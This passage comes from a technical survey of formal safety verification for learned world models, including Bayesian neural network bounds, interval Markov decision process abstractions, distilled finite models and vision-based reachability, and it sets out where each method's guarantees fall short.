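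All these bounds apply to the approximate posterior, and a worse approximation can produce a better bound. Wicker and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which returns a list of sampled weights, with variational inference, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior. For policies from reinforcement learning on one obstacle layout, the average bound was 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 with variational inference. They attribute the difference to variational inference's known tendency to underestimate uncertainty. Choosing between the methods by their bounds alone would therefore favor the worse approximation.

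The model also draws new weights at every step, as if the true theory kept changing. This can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose that under one theory a robot drifts 1 cm to the left at every step, under another it drifts 1 cm to the right, and each theory has probability ½. Whichever theory is true, the robot is 50 cm off course after 50 steps. If the model redraws the theory at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, and the probability of ending up at least 30 cm off course is about 1 in 42,000. The verifier could avoid this error by following each box of weights through all 50 steps and adding up the boxes only at the end, but its ranges of states would grow over more steps.

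### One network with known noise

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) uses a neural network with fixed weights. All the randomness in the model comes from noise with a known normal distribution. This lets the verifier turn the network into an interval Markov decision process, with one state for each cell of the modelled region and one for everything outside it.

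To find the range of probabilities for moving from one cell to another, the verifier uses linear bounds to enclose everything the network can output for the starting cell. Suppose these bounds show that the next temperature, before noise is added, is between 24 and 26 degrees. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the target cell runs from 26 to 28. The probability of landing in the target is highest when the temperature before noise is closest to the middle of the target, here 26 degrees, and lowest when it is farthest away, here 24. The probability is therefore between 0.023 and 0.477. In several dimensions, the verifier can change coordinates so that the noise in different variables is independent, then do the same calculation for each variable and multiply the results.

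As with the hall's interval model, the true probability of success lies between the lowest and highest ones. There is no fixed time limit, so the specification can be "eventually reach the target and never touch an obstacle". When the bounds are too far apart, the program splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty.

The largest test had five state variables and, for each of three actions, a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. It took about two hours on a laptop processor and ended with about 15,000 cells, fewer than a uniform grid with only seven parts per variable. In another test, a car with three state variables had to overtake an obstacle. The program took 36 minutes and produced about 10,000 cells, roughly a fifth as many as a uniform grid made entirely of cells the size of its smallest ones.

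This method is more precise than using boxes of weights because it ignores uncertainty about the theory. The verifier analyzes only the best-fitting network, so the bounds don't account for a very different network that fits the data almost as well. Engineers could repeat the analysis for many networks drawn from a posterior and average the results, which would correctly keep the theory fixed within each run. The average would still cover only the networks drawn, and a thousand networks at two hours each would take 83 days on that laptop, though many computers could share the work.

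Later work, such as *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), still turns systems with added noise into interval models. Gracia and Lahijanian's tighter abstraction might also narrow the bounds for neural networks.

### A small model with a measured error

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, train a neural network to sort the states of a continuous environment into a finite number of groups. They also train a model of how the groups follow one another, and a simplified policy that sees only the current group. The result is an ordinary finite Markov decision process, so the verifier can check any property it could check in other finite models, and it doesn't have to analyse a neural network. The simplified policy, which the verifier has analysed, then replaces the original in the environment.

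The finite model is only an approximation, so they measure its error. They run the simplified policy in the real environment (in practice, usually a simulator) and compare the distribution of next groups with the model's prediction. The average difference is the transition loss, L_P. A similar average for rewards is L_R. For a discount factor γ, which makes each step count γ times as much as the one before, they have the bound

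average error ≤ (L_R + γ × L_P) / (1 − γ)

The error is the largest difference in value between a state and its group across a family of discounted properties, including the probability of reaching a failure. If the rewards match exactly, L_P is 0.0001 and γ is 0.99, the average error is at most 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.0099. The bound divides by 1 − γ, here 0.01, because a small mistake in each step can affect all later steps.

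The average weights each state by how often the simplified policy visits it in the long run. The whole 0.0099 could therefore come from one percent of visits on which the model is almost completely wrong. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference between two individual states in the same group, but this bound grows as the states become rarer. If each state accounts for one visit in a hundred, the bound in the example is 0.0099 × (100 + 100) = 1.98, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Most dangerous states are rare under any reasonable policy, so the bound is weakest for the states that matter most to a safety verifier.

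Discounting causes another problem because it understates the probability of late failures. With γ = 0.99, a failure certain to happen at step 500 counts as a probability of only 0.0066. The verifier can correct for this by dividing the discounted probability by γⁿ, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within n steps. For 100 steps, this multiplies both the estimate and its error by about 2.7.

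The losses are estimated from samples, so the bound holds only with a chosen statistical confidence. Delgrange and colleagues also assume that the environment keeps returning to the same states, for example because it restarts after every failure, and that no group mixes states with different labels, such as "safe" and "failed". Unlike the two previous methods, theirs compares the model with the environment, but only for one policy. A new policy may visit states where nobody has measured the error.

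### Predicting what a camera will show

Many robots steer by camera, but there is usually no formula for the image a camera will produce in a given state. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained a neural network to compute that image. It takes a few state variables, such as a car's distance and speed, and returns a greyscale picture of 96 by 96 pixels. A second network, the controller, turns the picture into an action. Known equations of motion then give the next state, so the image network is the only learned part of the world model.

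Earlier work used image generators that take random numbers as input along with the state, which makes the images more varied. A verifier then has to cover every value of the random numbers, including those that produce images no real camera would. Geng and colleagues removed these inputs, so each state produces exactly one image. The verifier starts with a cell of states, uses linear bounds to find the possible actions, computes a box that contains all the next states, and repeats this for 20 steps. If the property holds everywhere in these boxes, the verifier has proved it for the whole cell. It can prove in the same way that the property fails for the whole cell. If it can prove neither, it splits the cell and tries again.

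They tested this on a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator, and on three standard control problems:

| Task | Property over 20 steps | State variables | Share of starting states settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | The car reaches the hilltop | 2 | 99.0% |
| Pendulum | The angle drops to 0.15 or less | 2 | 95.7% |
| CartPole | The pole's angle never exceeds 12 degrees | 4 | 91.8% |
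| Braking | The car doesn't crash and ends up close behind the other vehicle | 4 | 44.5% |

"Settled" includes starting states for which the verifier proved that the property fails, so 99 percent settled doesn't mean that 99 percent were proved safe. The time limit was 400 seconds for the tasks with two variables and 800 seconds for the others. The horizon of twenty steps is also very short, at 0.4 seconds for CartPole and 2 seconds for the braking car.

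Geng and colleagues checked which parts of their design mattered. Removing the random inputs tightened the bounds. On CartPole, the average width of the computed range for the property's safety margin fell from 0.963 to 0.015. The controller still did not always behave as it would with real images, so they added a training penalty for differences between its actions on real and predicted images. On MountainCar, the penalty cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018 and the deviation from the real trajectory from 3.05 to 0.07 percent of the state range.

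How the verifier split cells also mattered. For cells that seem to lie wholly on one side of the boundary between success and failure, it simulates the centre of each possible half and splits along the variable that changes the controller's actions most. On CartPole, this left 8 percent of the starting states unsettled at the time limit, compared with 22 percent when halving every variable and 63 percent when splitting along the variable that most affects the property. The cart's speed has little effect on whether the pole stays up for 20 steps, but it changes where the cart appears in later images, so not splitting along it leaves the range of possible images too wide. The simulations only guide the search, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make a proof unsound.

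On average, the image and controller networks caused 67 to 78 percent of the extra width in the boxes, and the equations of motion caused the rest. Plain interval bounds take less computation, which allowed many more splits, but with these bounds and uniform splitting the verifier reached no definite result on CartPole or Pendulum.

These proofs apply to a robot that receives predicted images. On the braking task, trajectories with predicted images differed from those with the simulator's images by an average of 4.45 percent of the state range, and no theorem limits the largest difference. If engineers could prove that the controller's actions on a real image and on the predicted one always differ by at most some amount e, the verifier could widen every range of actions by e, and the proof would also cover the real camera. Geng and colleagues' average errors can't serve as e. They suggest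 a statistical bound on the difference between trajectories as future work.

A model with one image per state also can't represent a dirty lens or a low sun unless these are among the state variables. Random inputs represented such variation poorly because their range had no physical meaning. But leaving the variation out makes the model tighter partly by making it less complete. Geng and colleagues expect difficulty with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

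### A plan for models that agents verify as they learn

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making verification part of learning. The paper is a research agenda and has no experiments of its own. As evidence that the agenda is feasible, it cites the distilled models above, theorems about updating a learned policy without making it worse, and methods for composing verified policies.

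The rest is still only planned. Rewards would come from formal specifications, written in a logic that an agent can provably learn from a reasonable amount of data. A verifier would check the policy throughout training and send the agent to collect more data where the safety margin is too small. The agent would also keep updating its estimate of the model's error, because Delgrange considers current estimates conservative and often tied to a fixed set of data. His example is a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark that route as uncertified.

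In the most ambitious part of the proposal, a large language model would write new world models when the robot meets something unfamiliar. It would turn a few observations into a program in PRISM's input language, and a verifier would check the program and return counterexamples. The language model would revise the program until the robot could use it to plan, and the robot's next observations would start another round. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow, and errors may grow as the models and specifications change.

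A program like this would have many of the properties a verifier needs, including a formal semantics and exact probabilities. But if the language model's data includes no forklifts in the shortcut and the model leaves them out of the program, the program may still pass every check.

Safe policy improvement, the theory behind the theorems he cites, is more cautious here. The agent keeps a set of world models that are consistent with its data and changes its policy only if the new policy is better under all of them. This resembles the cautious harm bound, which uses the worst theory that remains plausible. Delgrange says these methods work for small problems where an agent can store a separate entry for every state, but need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces. The deep-learning version has theorems but no practical algorithm yet for choosing actions with the world model.

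### How far do these results go?

The four methods that people have tested give quite different kinds of guarantee:

| Method | What the verifier handles | Horizon | Bound | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (Wicker and colleagues) | 4 variables | 50 steps | Lower bound on the probability of success | The approximate posterior, with new weights at every step |
| Interval model (Adams and colleagues) | 5 variables in about 15,000 cells | No fixed limit | Lower and upper bounds on the probability of success | One network and normally distributed noise |
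| Distilled model (Delgrange and colleagues) | A finite learned model | No fixed limit, but discounted | Average error, with statistical confidence | The policy's usual states |
| Camera model (Geng and colleagues) | 4 variables and an image | 20 steps | Proof of success or failure for each cell | Predicted images and known equations of motion |

Each network in the five-variable test of Adams and colleagues has about 41,500 parameters, and the image and controller networks of Geng and colleagues have about 68,000 together. Both figures are far below the hundred million that ARIA had in mind. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how confident people can be in them, and learned world models seem to have the same problem.

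None of these papers shows how to bound harm under an open-ended posterior over theories. Wicker and colleagues come closest, since theirs is the only method with a posterior, but all their theories are settings of the same weights, and each predicts the same four variables from the same inputs. If the robot's wheels wear down and wear isn't one of the variables, no setting of the weights can track it. A posterior that included wear, and perhaps other hidden causes, would need theories with different variables, and the verifier would have to divide a different state space for each.

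Programs written by a language model could describe such different theories. If the robot can observe the whole state, the probability a program assigns to a log is the product of its probabilities for each move. With a prior over programs, engineers could therefore compute the relative weights of any two and bound the probability of harm under each. Delgrange's plan doesn't include these weights. Adding them would give a posterior over the programs the language model had written, but it wouldn't bound the total weight of all other programs.
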